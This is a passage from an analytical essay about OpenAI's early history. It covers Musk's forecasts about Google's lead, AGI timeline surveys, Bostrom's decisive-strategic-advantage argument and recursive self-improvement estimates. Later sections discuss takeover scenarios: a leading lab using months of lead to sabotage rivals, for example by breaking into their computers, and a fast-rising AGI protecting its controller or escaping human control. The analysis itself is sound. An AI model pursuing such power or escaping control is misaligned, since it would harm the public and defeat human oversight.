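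Other ways of counting raise Google's share, but to no more than 14 per cent. prlz77 finds 121 submissions, or 13 per cent, with at least one Google author. A second method divides each paper among its authors' institutions, so that a university with one of three authors gets a third of a paper. By that method Google had 46.1 accepted papers and an acceptance rate of 56 per cent, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *【一文打尽 ICLR 2018】9大演讲,DeepMind、谷歌最新干货抢鲜看* (2018). Those figures imply about 82 submissions, so this is probably the count Karpathy used. Google's share of the conference's 337 accepted papers was 14 per cent.

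That share probably includes DeepMind's papers. The same article lists 21 DeepMind papers at the conference, which should have put DeepMind in the top ten institutions if it had been counted separately, but it isn't there. If the share does leave them out, adding all 21 would raise Google's total only to 20 per cent.

Google was still well ahead of any single competitor. It had about three and a half times as many accepted papers as Berkeley, which came second, and its acceptance rate was far above the conference average of 36 per cent. Google (2018) announced that more than 130 of its researchers would attend, which was over twice the number of people OpenAI employed the previous summer. But the largest contributor to a field can produce a small part of its work, and everyone else could read the papers Google published there.

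Karpathy warned Musk that papers were an imperfect measure, since not every company made publishing a priority. Brockman made the same point that night in OpenAI's defence, writing that the laboratory didn't encourage its staff to write papers. He preferred to judge it by results, and he gave Musk a list of the most important ones of recent years. Six of the ten came from outside Google and DeepMind:

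| Result | What it did | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs | Sutskever and colleagues at university |
| Variational autoencoder (2013) | Learned a compact description of data and generated new examples from it | Diederik Kingma at university |
| Generative adversarial network (2014) | Trained one network to make images and another to spot the fakes | Goodfellow at university |
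| One-on-one Dota 2 (2017) | Beat leading human players | OpenAI |
| Progressive GAN (2017) | Made sharp, realistic pictures of faces | Nvidia |
| Unsupervised translation (2017) | Learned to translate without matching pairs of sentences | Facebook |

The other four were DeepMind's AlphaZero, its speech generator WaveNet, its Atari-playing program and Google's machine translation, which Brockman credited to Sutskever. Brockman had an interest in this selection, because three of the ten results came from people OpenAI had by then hired. He also left out two results that matter a great deal in retrospect. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design on which ChatGPT depends, in June 2017. Microsoft's residual networks of 2015 made very deep networks practical to train, and they support his case.

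The three oldest results in the table came from universities, and companies then hired the researchers behind them. Google hired Goodfellow, lost him to OpenAI and then rehired him. Since ideas and people moved around like this, Google probably couldn't have kept a lead in either for long without some advantage that others couldn't copy or hire. By 2018, Karpathy thought that advantage was scale.

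### The view from Microsoft

The founders had reasons to exaggerate Google's lead, so it is useful to have the opinion of a large competitor, Microsoft. When its chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave pre-trial testimony on 24 September 2025, a lawyer asked him whether Google had been "by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015". "I would say so, yeah," he answered, according to PC Gamer. The phrase was the lawyer's, although the lawyer attributed it to an earlier statement by Nadella. Nadella couldn't remember which breakthroughs DeepMind had made by then, but he did remember that Google had both DeepMind and Google Brain and was publishing work from many projects. He was speaking ten years later, in a case in which Musk was suing Microsoft, so his testimony is weaker evidence than anything Microsoft's managers wrote at the time.

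Better evidence comes from a letter that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent to Nadella and Bill Gates in June 2019. Internal Tech Emails' *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2024) reproduces its opening. Scott wrote that he had been "highly dismissive" while AI laboratories competed over "game-playing" stunts, and that this had been a mistake. He said the laboratories had used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. When he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training such models, he became "very, very worried".

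Quartz reports that Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. He called its staff very smart but wrote that the teams working on the core of deep learning were very small. He also noticed that Gmail's automatic sentence completion was getting "scarily good". Microsoft was one of the richest companies in the world, so Google's lead can't have come only from money. A competitor also needed people who knew how to use thousands of machines at once, and years of work on the systems that connected those machines.

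Scott was arguing for a large investment, so he had a reason to make the gap sound alarming. Nadella forwarded the letter that evening to the finance chief, Amy Hood, with a note that it explained "why I want us to do this" (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). The letter became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*. The letter's exhibit number begins with "DX", which usually marks a defendant's exhibit, so Google probably introduced it.

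Scott feared that Microsoft would fall behind in products and infrastructure, whereas the founders feared a monopoly on AGI. In an email that came out at the 2026 trial, quoted by Big Technology, he called himself "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". His letter therefore supports the founders' belief that Google was far ahead, but not their belief that this lead might give it sole control of AGI.

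Scott was impressed by the ambition of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, and he named OpenAI first. Less than six months earlier, Musk had written that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant to the other two.

### Musk's two forecasts

Karpathy sent Musk the conference figures in a chart on which Google had less than a tenth of the papers. Musk sent his forecast of "certain failure" 42 minutes later, on 31 January 2018, so the chart may have helped to persuade him.

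On 26 December 2018, Elon Musk wrote that OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX, and linked to a newspaper article on AlphaZero's success at chess. A few days later he wrote that OpenAI "will only get further behind" and that he was surprised the others couldn't see it.

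Both forecasts were conditional. In January Musk wrote that OpenAI would fail unless it took "immediate and dramatic action", and in December that it had no chance "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". OpenAI did then change dramatically, setting up its capped-profit company in March 2019 and receiving a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft that July. Its later success therefore doesn't refute his forecasts, and he was right that a charity with about $50 million a year could not keep up with Google for long.

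Musk was wrong about what it would take to change this. In December 2018 he wrote that "several hundred million" dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". But by June 2019, before Microsoft had invested anything, Scott was taking OpenAI seriously because of work it had done with a small fraction of that money. OpenAI did eventually need many billions, as its managers expected, but it could become relevant first and raise most of the money afterwards.

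Musk also misapplied his own rule of overestimating competitors. In 2016 he had used it to argue for working harder. After the December forecast he repeated it and accused the others of ignoring it. Overestimating a competitor is sensible when deciding how hard to prepare, but not when deciding whether to carry on, because anyone who exaggerates a competitor's strength enough will conclude that they should give up.

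### Tesla as the "cash cow"

In his letter of January 2018, Karpathy said he thought OpenAI's funding could never reach the scale it needed. He didn't think becoming an ordinary company would solve the problem, because building a product from nothing would take a long time and distract from research, and investors might push OpenAI in the wrong direction. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would fund it "as its cash cow".

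Karpathy compared the plan to a two-stage rocket. Tesla had already built the first stage, which consisted of the Model 3's factories and suppliers, onboard computer and permanent internet connection. The second stage would be a fully self-driving system trained at large scale, which OpenAI's researchers would help finish. He expected it to work in two to three years. Tesla would then sell many cars and trucks, and the income would fund AI research at Google's scale. He could see nothing else that might raise that much money within ten years. Musk forwarded the letter to Sutskever and Brockman four hours later, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right".

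The plan was a reasonable answer to a shortage of money, but it depended on a difficult technical forecast. When Karpathy's three years were up in early 2021, Tesla had no car on sale that could drive itself without supervision, so an OpenAI that relied on that income would still have been waiting for it. Both men also had an interest in the plan, since Karpathy worked for Tesla, and Musk ran it and had just failed to get control of OpenAI by other means. The gap in spending was a good reason to stop relying on donations, but it didn't make Tesla the only alternative.

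### The payer they overlooked

Karpathy tentatively suggested two other large companies, Apple and Amazon, but thought they wouldn't work because of "incompatible company DNA". He didn't mention Microsoft.

Musk had less excuse for overlooking Microsoft. In September 2016 it offered OpenAI computing for $10 million over three years that would have cost $60 million at list prices, and the list price was several times OpenAI's total spending that year. PC Gamer reports that Musk had called Nadella himself to get a large discount. But the draft terms required OpenAI to "evangelize" Microsoft's products, and Musk wrote to Altman that reading them "made me feel nauseous". He accepted after Microsoft dropped that condition, saying it would be worth far more than $50 million not to look like Microsoft's marketing tool. This may be why he later thought of Microsoft as a company that wanted publicity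 from OpenAI rather than one that might fund it to compete with Google.

Musk also received several signs that companies would pay. On the night of his first forecast, Brockman told him that the people OpenAI had approached had a "very large appetite" for investing, rather than donating. On 25 March 2018 Zilis reported that four or five large companies were interested in an investment with returns capped at 50 times the amount invested, and that they seemed willing "just for access reasons". On 17 December Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. In the same letter, Altman reported fast progress on language and hoped to have "a good dialogue bot" the following year. Musk replied "Sounds good" five minutes later. Nine days after that, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at zero.

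So the second forecast was too confident, even given what was known at the time. Musk could reasonably have doubted that any of these companies would pay enough, since interest in a capped return is far from a commitment to invest, but he couldn't reasonably have been certain that none would.

Musk and Karpathy both treated Google's lead as a fixed obstacle, but it also gave other companies a reason to help OpenAI. Scott's letter describes this from inside Microsoft. Microsoft had money but lacked people who could train large models, and the further it fell behind Google, the more reason it had to pay OpenAI, which had those people but too little money. Musk and Karpathy could have seen this without predicting ChatGPT by asking which other companies would fear Google.

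Karpathy's warnings about investors and products have held up better than his plan. According to Big Technology, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, testified in 2026 that OpenAI had changed from a research laboratory where people could talk about AGI safety into a more product-focused organisation. Microsoft's executives complained that OpenAI was using them, and Scott wrote that it was treating Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

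By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was roughly level with Google at the front of the field and ahead of it by some measures. Anthropic was the third leading competitor.

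## Whether AGI looked near and whether its first builder could shut out the rest

Google could turn its lead into sole control of AGI only if AGI arrived while Google was still ahead and the first builder could stop anyone else from building another. If AGI was forty years away, Google's lead in 2016 hardly mattered, because rivals would have decades to catch up. If AGI was three years away but a competitor could match Google's six months later, Google would have had sole control for only those six months.

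### The founders' dates

On 19 February 2016, Musk wrote to other OpenAI founders that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" rose every year. He thought it might not pass 50 per cent within two or three years, but it "likely moves past 10%", which didn't sound crazy to him given DeepMind's resources. He didn't define a deep mind but probably meant something close to AGI. He had begun the letter by wondering why researchers were taking so long to work out how a machine could form concepts, a problem that "doesn't sound super hard".

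Sutskever replied the same morning. He didn't mention the 10 per cent, but he gave reasons to doubt it. A machine that understood concepts would still have to learn from unlabelled data, apply what it learned in one task to another, and keep learning throughout its life. The field was also "doing pretty badly with language". He expected progress on these problems but gave no date for AGI. Key ideas were missing, and he couldn't tell whether computers were fast enough. Sutskever knew far more about deep learning than Musk, so his reply is the better guide to what a well-informed person could believe in early 2016, which was that nobody knew how to build AGI.

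By 12 July 2017 he was much bolder. He had noticed that AI breakthroughs consistently came from models that took seven to ten days to train. He reasoned that researchers lose track of longer experiments and use a bigger model when an experiment is shorter, so the speed of their hardware limits what they can discover. He saw good reason to believe that this hardware would become ten times faster every year for four or five years. In "as little as four years", an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He allowed two to four more years for finding the algorithm, so his earliest dates for AGI fell between 2023 and 2025.

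That letter and his update of 20 July, both in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, also contain forecasts with closer deadlines:

| Sutskever's forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's program beats all humans at one-on-one Dota 2 | August 2017 | It beat leading players on 11 August |
| OpenAI "completely" solves adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool an AI) | August 2017 | Still unsolved |
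| A physical robot hand solves a Rubik's cube | September 2017 | OpenAI showed this in October 2019 |
| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Still unsolved |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | AI systems began to settle open problems in the mid-2020s |
| AIs consistently win programming competitions | July 2020 | About five years late |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that passes the Turing test | July 2020 | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 |

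The Dota forecast came true on time, but it concerned a project that OpenAI had nearly finished. Sutskever was several years too early on mathematics, programming and conversation, and much too optimistic about robots. His forecast that hardware would improve tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years, was also too high. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the computing used to train AI models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. That is roughly 250 to 600 times in four years, even though it counts extra chips as well as faster ones.

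On 31 January 2018, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever were able to "convince reputable people" that AGI "can really happen" in "≤10 years", which would be by January 2028. This isn't quite a forecast, because he was reporting on fundraising, and something that *can* happen in ten years may still be unlikely. That April, after talking to Altman, Zilis wrote to Musk that the Dota program had improved so sharply that staff were apparently worrying that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. Her account was second-hand, but it is better evidence that people at OpenAI believed in short timelines, because the staff weren't asking anyone for money.

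Musk's estimate is hard to judge. DeepMind did not build AGI by early 2019, but that is consistent with his giving it only a 10 per cent chance. Ten years later, he still thought AGI had not arrived. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that in his testimony of April 2026 he described AGI as AI "as smart as any human" and said "we are getting close to that point".

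Hassabis gave much longer estimates in public, telling interviewers in 2015 and 2016 that human-level AI was decades away. He had a reason to reassure people, since he ran the laboratory they were worried about. His co-founder Shane Legg had for years predicted on his personal blog that it would arrive in the second half of the 2020s. The founders could therefore have found support within DeepMind for a fairly short timeline, but not for AGI within two or three years.

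### What other researchers expected

In May and June 2016, a few months after Musk's letter, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21 per cent) replied. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the combined forecast, this had a 50 per cent chance of happening within 45 years and a 10 per cent chance within nine.

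Musk was less eccentric than he looks if we compare 10 per cent forecasts. The researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of success by 2025, and he gave the same chance by 2018 or 2019. Their test was also harder than AGI as usually defined, because it included physical work and price, so they would presumably have expected AGI earlier. But they were estimating the chance that anyone would succeed, while Musk's 10 per cent was for DeepMind alone. He must have thought the chance for the whole field was higher.

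The survey also shows how unreliable such forecasts are. When some respondents were asked instead when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which is nearly the same question, the date for a 50 per cent chance moved from 45 years away to 122. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to surpass people at everything in 30 years, compared with 74 for North Americans. AI researchers expected their own job to be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on the region.

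They erred in the opposite direction from Sutskever. They expected machines to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a famously hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian students, in about 34 years, and to produce publishable theorems routinely in about 43. AI systems matched the best Putnam entrants by 2025, 25 years early. A careful reader in 2017 could not have known which forecast was closer, and would have been wise to give some weight to each.

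The answers about what happens after machines surpass people are the most useful for judging whether a lead could become a monopoly. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of that point. Half thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was probably wrong, while 29 per cent thought it was likely to be right. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which four groups of experts expected the step to superintelligence to take less than 30 years. Its definition of human-level AI was looser, so a longer interval is natural, but anything like 30 years would give competitors plenty of time to catch up.

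The two figures from 2016 can be multiplied for a rough estimate of the danger as the field saw it. A 10 per cent chance of machines surpassing people by 2025, times a 10 per cent chance of a very fast rise afterwards, is 1 per cent, and Google would also have had to get there first. The combined figure could be higher, because AGI that arrived early might also be more likely to improve quickly. Most researchers would have considered the founders' scenario unlikely, but few could have ruled it out.

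### Bostrom's argument for a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, starts from a simple relation:

*rate of improvement = effort spent on improving the machine ÷ difficulty of improving it further*

While people do the research, the effort grows slowly. Once the machine does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement also adds to the effort behind the next one. If the difficulty of making improvements stays the same, the machine's ability grows exponentially. If the difficulty falls, its ability grows faster than that. But if the difficulty rises quickly enough, progress slows even though the machine is doing the work.

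Bostrom compared the length of this rise with the usual gap between technological competitors, which is a few months to a few years. If the rise takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before the runner-up begins, and can act while nobody can resist. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it takes months or years, either outcome is possible. A small lead is therefore enough to shut out the rest when the rise is fast, so the founders didn't need to believe that Google was decades ahead to fear a monopoly.

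A project with the power to dominate the world might choose not to use it, so a monopoly on AGI requires an owner who is both able and willing to enforce it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Bostrom discussed this case and thought that an AI, or people advised by one, might be less hesitant than the United States was.

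Self-play, in which AI programs learn by competing with one another, gave Sutskever a reason to expect runaway improvement. In June 2017 he told Musk it was "magical" because the programs' opponents improve along with them, so the way to win is to become "more and more intelligent, without bound". In January 2018 Brockman called self-play OpenAI's "credible path" and cited Dota and AlphaGo as proof that it worked. If they were right, the laboratory with the most computers could train its programs against each other and pull steadily ahead of the others. But games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program that improves without limit at Go learns nothing about biology or politics. Sutskever didn't explain what kind of contest would teach those subjects.

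### What a six-month lead is worth

The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in capability that a given head start produces. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a hypothetical laboratory six months ahead of a competitor improving equally fast would lead by 7 points.

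Suppose that above a certain score, AI starts to speed up its makers' research, and a laboratory's pace then doubles every three months. The leader reaches that score six months before the follower. The table gives the leader's advantage in points for three cases: AI never speeds up research, the speed-up lasts only six months before the old pace returns, and the speed-up continues.

| Time since the leader reached the score | Steady progress | Speed-up ends after six months | Speed-up continues |
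|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 months | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| 12 months | 7 | 7 | 61 |

With steady progress, the lead stays at 7 points and the follower soon reaches the leader's current level. If the speed-up continues, the lead grows to 61 points after a year, which is more than four years of progress at the old pace. If the speed-up ends after six months, the leader is briefly far ahead, but the follower goes through the same speed-up half a year later and the lead returns to 7 points.

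In all three cases the follower is exactly six months behind, but the cases differ in how much the leader can do in that time that the follower can't. A leader who wanted sole control would have to use those six months to stop the follower, for example by buying up the supply of chips, breaking into the follower's computers or persuading a government to shut it down. Otherwise the follower would keep improving and reach each level six months after the leader.

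### How quickly ideas spread

Contrary to the example's assumption, the two laboratories learned from each other constantly in 2018. Karpathy told Musk that any advance published in a paper could be "almost immediately re-implemented". For example, Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released the first of its GPT models, which used that design.

This is strong evidence against a monopoly based on secret knowledge, at least for that period. It is weaker evidence about a company that thinks it is close to AGI. Google published the transformer as a useful advance in translation and had little reason to keep it secret. OpenAI's own founders planned to publish less as AGI approached, and Google could have done the same. Secrecy would have slowed the spread of ideas but not stopped it, since researchers take what they know to their next employer. All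 eight people who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023.

Karpathy added that algorithmic advances alone are "inert without the scale to also make them scary". In his view, anyone could copy an idea, but only a company with enough machines could turn it into something powerful. Google could therefore quickly erase a small laboratory's lead by copying its ideas, while a small laboratory that copied Google's would still lack the machines to catch up. So his point gives more reason to doubt that OpenAI could hold a monopoly than that Google could.

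Whether the need for hardware could keep others out depended on how much it would cost. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk he had reason to believe that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". Alphabet earned about twice that a year, but Microsoft earned roughly as much as Alphabet, Apple earned more than twice as much as Alphabet, and several governments could also have afforded it. If Sutskever was right, cost alone would have shut out universities and charities but left Google with a handful of rich competitors. Those competitors would have needed time to buy chips and build data centres, and they might not have had any if AI improved quickly.

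### How long leads have lasted since 2023

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, topped the Epoch index for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no model since has led for nearly as long. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to the early summer of 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks.

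Counting models rather than companies makes the companies look less secure than they were. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3-pro took the lead from OpenAI's own o3. But companies also lost the lead quickly. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 on 31 March 2025, and o3 passed Gemini 16 days later. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a laboratory privately using a much better model to speed up its research wouldn't appear as the leader.

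Followers with fewer resources caught up as well. In January 2024 the best closed model, whose maker keeps the trained network private, was 8.04 per cent ahead of the best open one on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers, according to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. By February 2025 the difference was 1.70 per cent. Chinese models closed most of their gap with American ones in a single year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives the American advantage on four standard tests:

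| Test | End of 2023 (percentage points) | End of 2024 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Part of this is an effect of the tests, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. When the leaders come close to that, the gap has to shrink even if they are still improving faster on harder problems.

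These figures can't show what Google would have done alone, because they come from a world in which the founders carried out their plan. OpenAI built GPT-4 and o1, and people who left it founded Anthropic. Without OpenAI, several of the 17 changes of leader would not have happened, and perhaps neither would the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT and paid for many of the others. Google might then have faced little competition for years. With less reason to hurry, it might also have moved more slowly and given others time to catch up.

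The record does count against the simpler belief that whoever is ahead will stay ahead. OpenAI's year-long lead with GPT-4 was the longest of the period, and it brought fame and customers but no power to stop Google or Anthropic from catching up. But GPT-4 couldn't do much AI research. If Bostrom was right, the leads that matter begin when a machine can do that research, and until recently there had been no such leads.

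### The dispute in 2026

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers called as an expert witness, told the Oakland jury that leads of this kind are still to come. "Whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage," he testified, and its lead would keep growing. He called the struggle "winner take all" and thought the struggle itself threatened humanity. ABC News reports that he charged Musk's side $5,000 an hour. Russell doesn't explain in the quoted testimony why the lead would grow, but the most likely reason is the one Bostrom gave.

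Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, tried in September 2026 to work out whether that feedback is strong enough. They ask when AI would cause a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds more researchers or chips. In their model this happens if three quantities multiplied together come to more than one:

1. How much the efficiency of algorithms grows for a given growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they take this as 1.
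2. How much each extra point on the Epoch index adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this.
3. How much better algorithms raise the index. Epoch's data suggest that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points.

For 1 × 6.5 × the unknown quantity to exceed 1, the unknown quantity must be more than about 0.15. This means each point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

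They estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. By 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.6. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

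They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it rests on people's impressions of their own work. Technical workers in another survey they cite reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4 per cent a point. But these averages can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, each added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. They also say the return has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

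An acceleration could run out in several ways. AI may speed up one part of the research while another part holds everything back. Some improvements have a ceiling: a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps to pick apples, and note that many observers think such agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. Any of these limits would produce the middle column of the six-month example, a burst that the follower soon repeats. But in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists wrote that they didn't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and couldn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

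Cunningham and colleagues come close to Russell's view of what this would mean for competition. They write that small gaps in skill between AI companies could become large gaps in "power over the world". They also describe a slower way for such gaps to grow, in which better AI brings a company more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which improve its AI further. This loop needs no sudden leap in research, and they consider it "self-evidently" under way. But it works for every company with customers, so it favours the leader only if customers and investors desert the others.

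Their work also bears on which company would have gained most from an acceleration in the founders' day. Some improvements to algorithms help only in very large training runs. In an appendix, they work through an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once a laboratory runs out of computing power to use them. A small laboratory that automated its research would then soon stop making progress, while one with many more machines could continue. Sutskever believed in 2017 that Google Brain had far more GPUs than anyone else. If computing power was the limit, an acceleration was less likely, but Google was the company best placed to benefit from one.

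A company in that position would still depend on other people for some time. It would need land, electricity and permits, which protesters can block. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The company would also need to keep control of its AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people might be more likely to lose control of AI systems that can build their own successors. Progress fast enough to let Google shut out its competitors would also have given it the least time to make sure that anyone could control its AGI.

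## Who would have controlled an AGI built at DeepMind

Google owned DeepMind and Demis Hassabis ran it, but the founders often wrote about them as if they were one opponent. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. Four months later, Musk predicted that Google would make everyone else irrelevant. If DeepMind had built an AGI, only one of the two, Hassabis or Google's owners, could have had the final say over it.

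Google's owners could easily have taken control of an AGI built at DeepMind. Google paid DeepMind's staff, owned the computers they used and could replace their managers. Larry Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin held special shares that together gave them just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Neither had a majority alone, so they controlled Google jointly.

Hassabis would have had to keep control of an AGI running on Google's machines and persuade his colleagues to help him defy the company. He might have managed this in a hard takeoff, if the AGI had become powerful enough to protect him before Google's managers understood what had happened. With slower progress, they would have had months to step in. The fear that Hassabis would control AGI therefore depends heavily on a hard takeoff, whereas Google's owners would have had the usual legal rights over DeepMind's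 work however slowly AGI arrived.

### Musk and Hassabis before OpenAI

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes how Musk and Hassabis met in 2012, when Hassabis visited SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so that some people would survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis suggested adding AI to the list, since machines might surpass people and decide to get rid of them. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind, later saying he had wanted to watch its progress rather than make a profit. Hassabis had therefore helped persuade Musk that AI was dangerous. Four years later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

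At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind. According to Isaacson, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the sale, and spoke to Hassabis for an hour by video call. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. Musk was apparently content for Hassabis to keep running DeepMind as long as Page didn't own it.

A year later, in November 2014, Musk was still fairly generous about DeepMind. In a comment on the website Edge, which he soon deleted, he cited DeepMind as proof of how fast AI was improving. He wrote that the leading companies recognised the danger and had done a great deal about safety, but he doubted they could keep a superintelligent machine under control. He was describing an accident, and didn't suggest that anyone at DeepMind wanted to rule.

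By February 2016 Musk was writing about "one mind to rule the world". His "extremely alarming" dinner with Hassabis may have changed his opinion, but Hassabis had also sold his company to the man Musk didn't want to have it, and Musk had started a competitor and fought DeepMind over staff. Either change could have made Hassabis seem more sinister to Musk even if Hassabis himself hadn't changed. Axios reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt, cross-examining Musk in 2026, implied that Musk's safety worries grew whenever someone else was in charge. Musk's view of DeepMind fits that pattern, since he was least hostile when he owned part of it and hoped to buy the rest.

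The other founders could have checked what Hassabis said in public. In January 2015 he and Musk signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. That month Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as a condition of buying DeepMind, and that he wanted it in place long before it was needed. Google had also accepted that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

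Signing the letter is weak evidence of good intentions, because someone who secretly wanted to rule the world could have signed it too. The conditions of DeepMind's sale are better evidence, because they limited what a buyer could do with the company and might have put some buyers off. They at least show that in 2014 Hassabis and his co-founders worried about what the owner of an AGI would do with it.

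### Where "one mind" may have come from

None of the published letters quotes Hassabis as saying that one person or one machine should rule. The closest thing to a source for Musk's charge is Hassabis's view about how to build AGI. He hoped to manage the risks by bringing the best developers together in a single team, according to *Book review*, a reader's discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). People sometimes compared this idea to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

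Mallaby calls the idea the "singleton vision". Bostrom had earlier used "singleton" for a world in which a single body makes the most important decisions and nobody can challenge it. That body could be a dictator, a machine or a democratic world government. Musk may have heard Hassabis argue for a single project, remembered Bostrom's word, and given the argument a hostile summary, "one mind to rule the world". This is a guess, but it requires fewer assumptions than a secret plan for world domination.

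A single team developing AGI would have had time to work on safety without rushing, as OpenAI's critics wanted for DeepMind. But if that team succeeded, it would have the only AGI. Hassabis's plan would therefore have produced the monopoly the founders feared even if his intentions were good, so they could object to it without calling him evil.

They would also have had to object to Altman's own "Manhattan Project for AI", which would have been the single team if he had hired everyone he wanted. The two plans differed in who would oversee the team, and in 2015 both men were proposing a board that didn't yet exist.

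People have also looked for evidence against Hassabis in the games he has made and played, but these are weak evidence that he wants power over others. PC Gamer notes that his games studio made *Evil Genius*, in which the player runs a villain's secret base. He has competed at a high level in *Diplomacy*, a board game that players often win by betraying their allies. The games show that he understands bluffing and finds villains funny, but millions of people who have no wish to rule anyone enjoy the same things.

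### Page and the "speciesist" insult

Musk told the jury that he had asked Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk called that insane, and Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" Musk testified, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. He then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on an open-source nonprofit.

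Several people overheard an argument of this kind. *The New York Times* reported in December 2023 that it took place at Musk's 44th birthday party, in the wine country of California, and that some of the more than thirty guests gathered round to listen. One witness was the physicist Max Tegmark, who described the debate in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), long before anyone sued OpenAI. The accounts agree about the insult but differ over what Page was defending:

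| Account | What Page argued |
|---|---|
| Tegmark (2017) | Digital life is the natural next step in evolution, and the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let it develop freely |
| Isaacson (2023) | It wouldn't matter if machines surpassed people, and a conscious machine would be as valuable as a conscious person |
| *The New York Times* (2023) | People will merge with machines, many kinds of intelligence will compete for resources, and the best will win |
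| Musk's testimony (2026) | Human extinction would be fine as long as AI survived |

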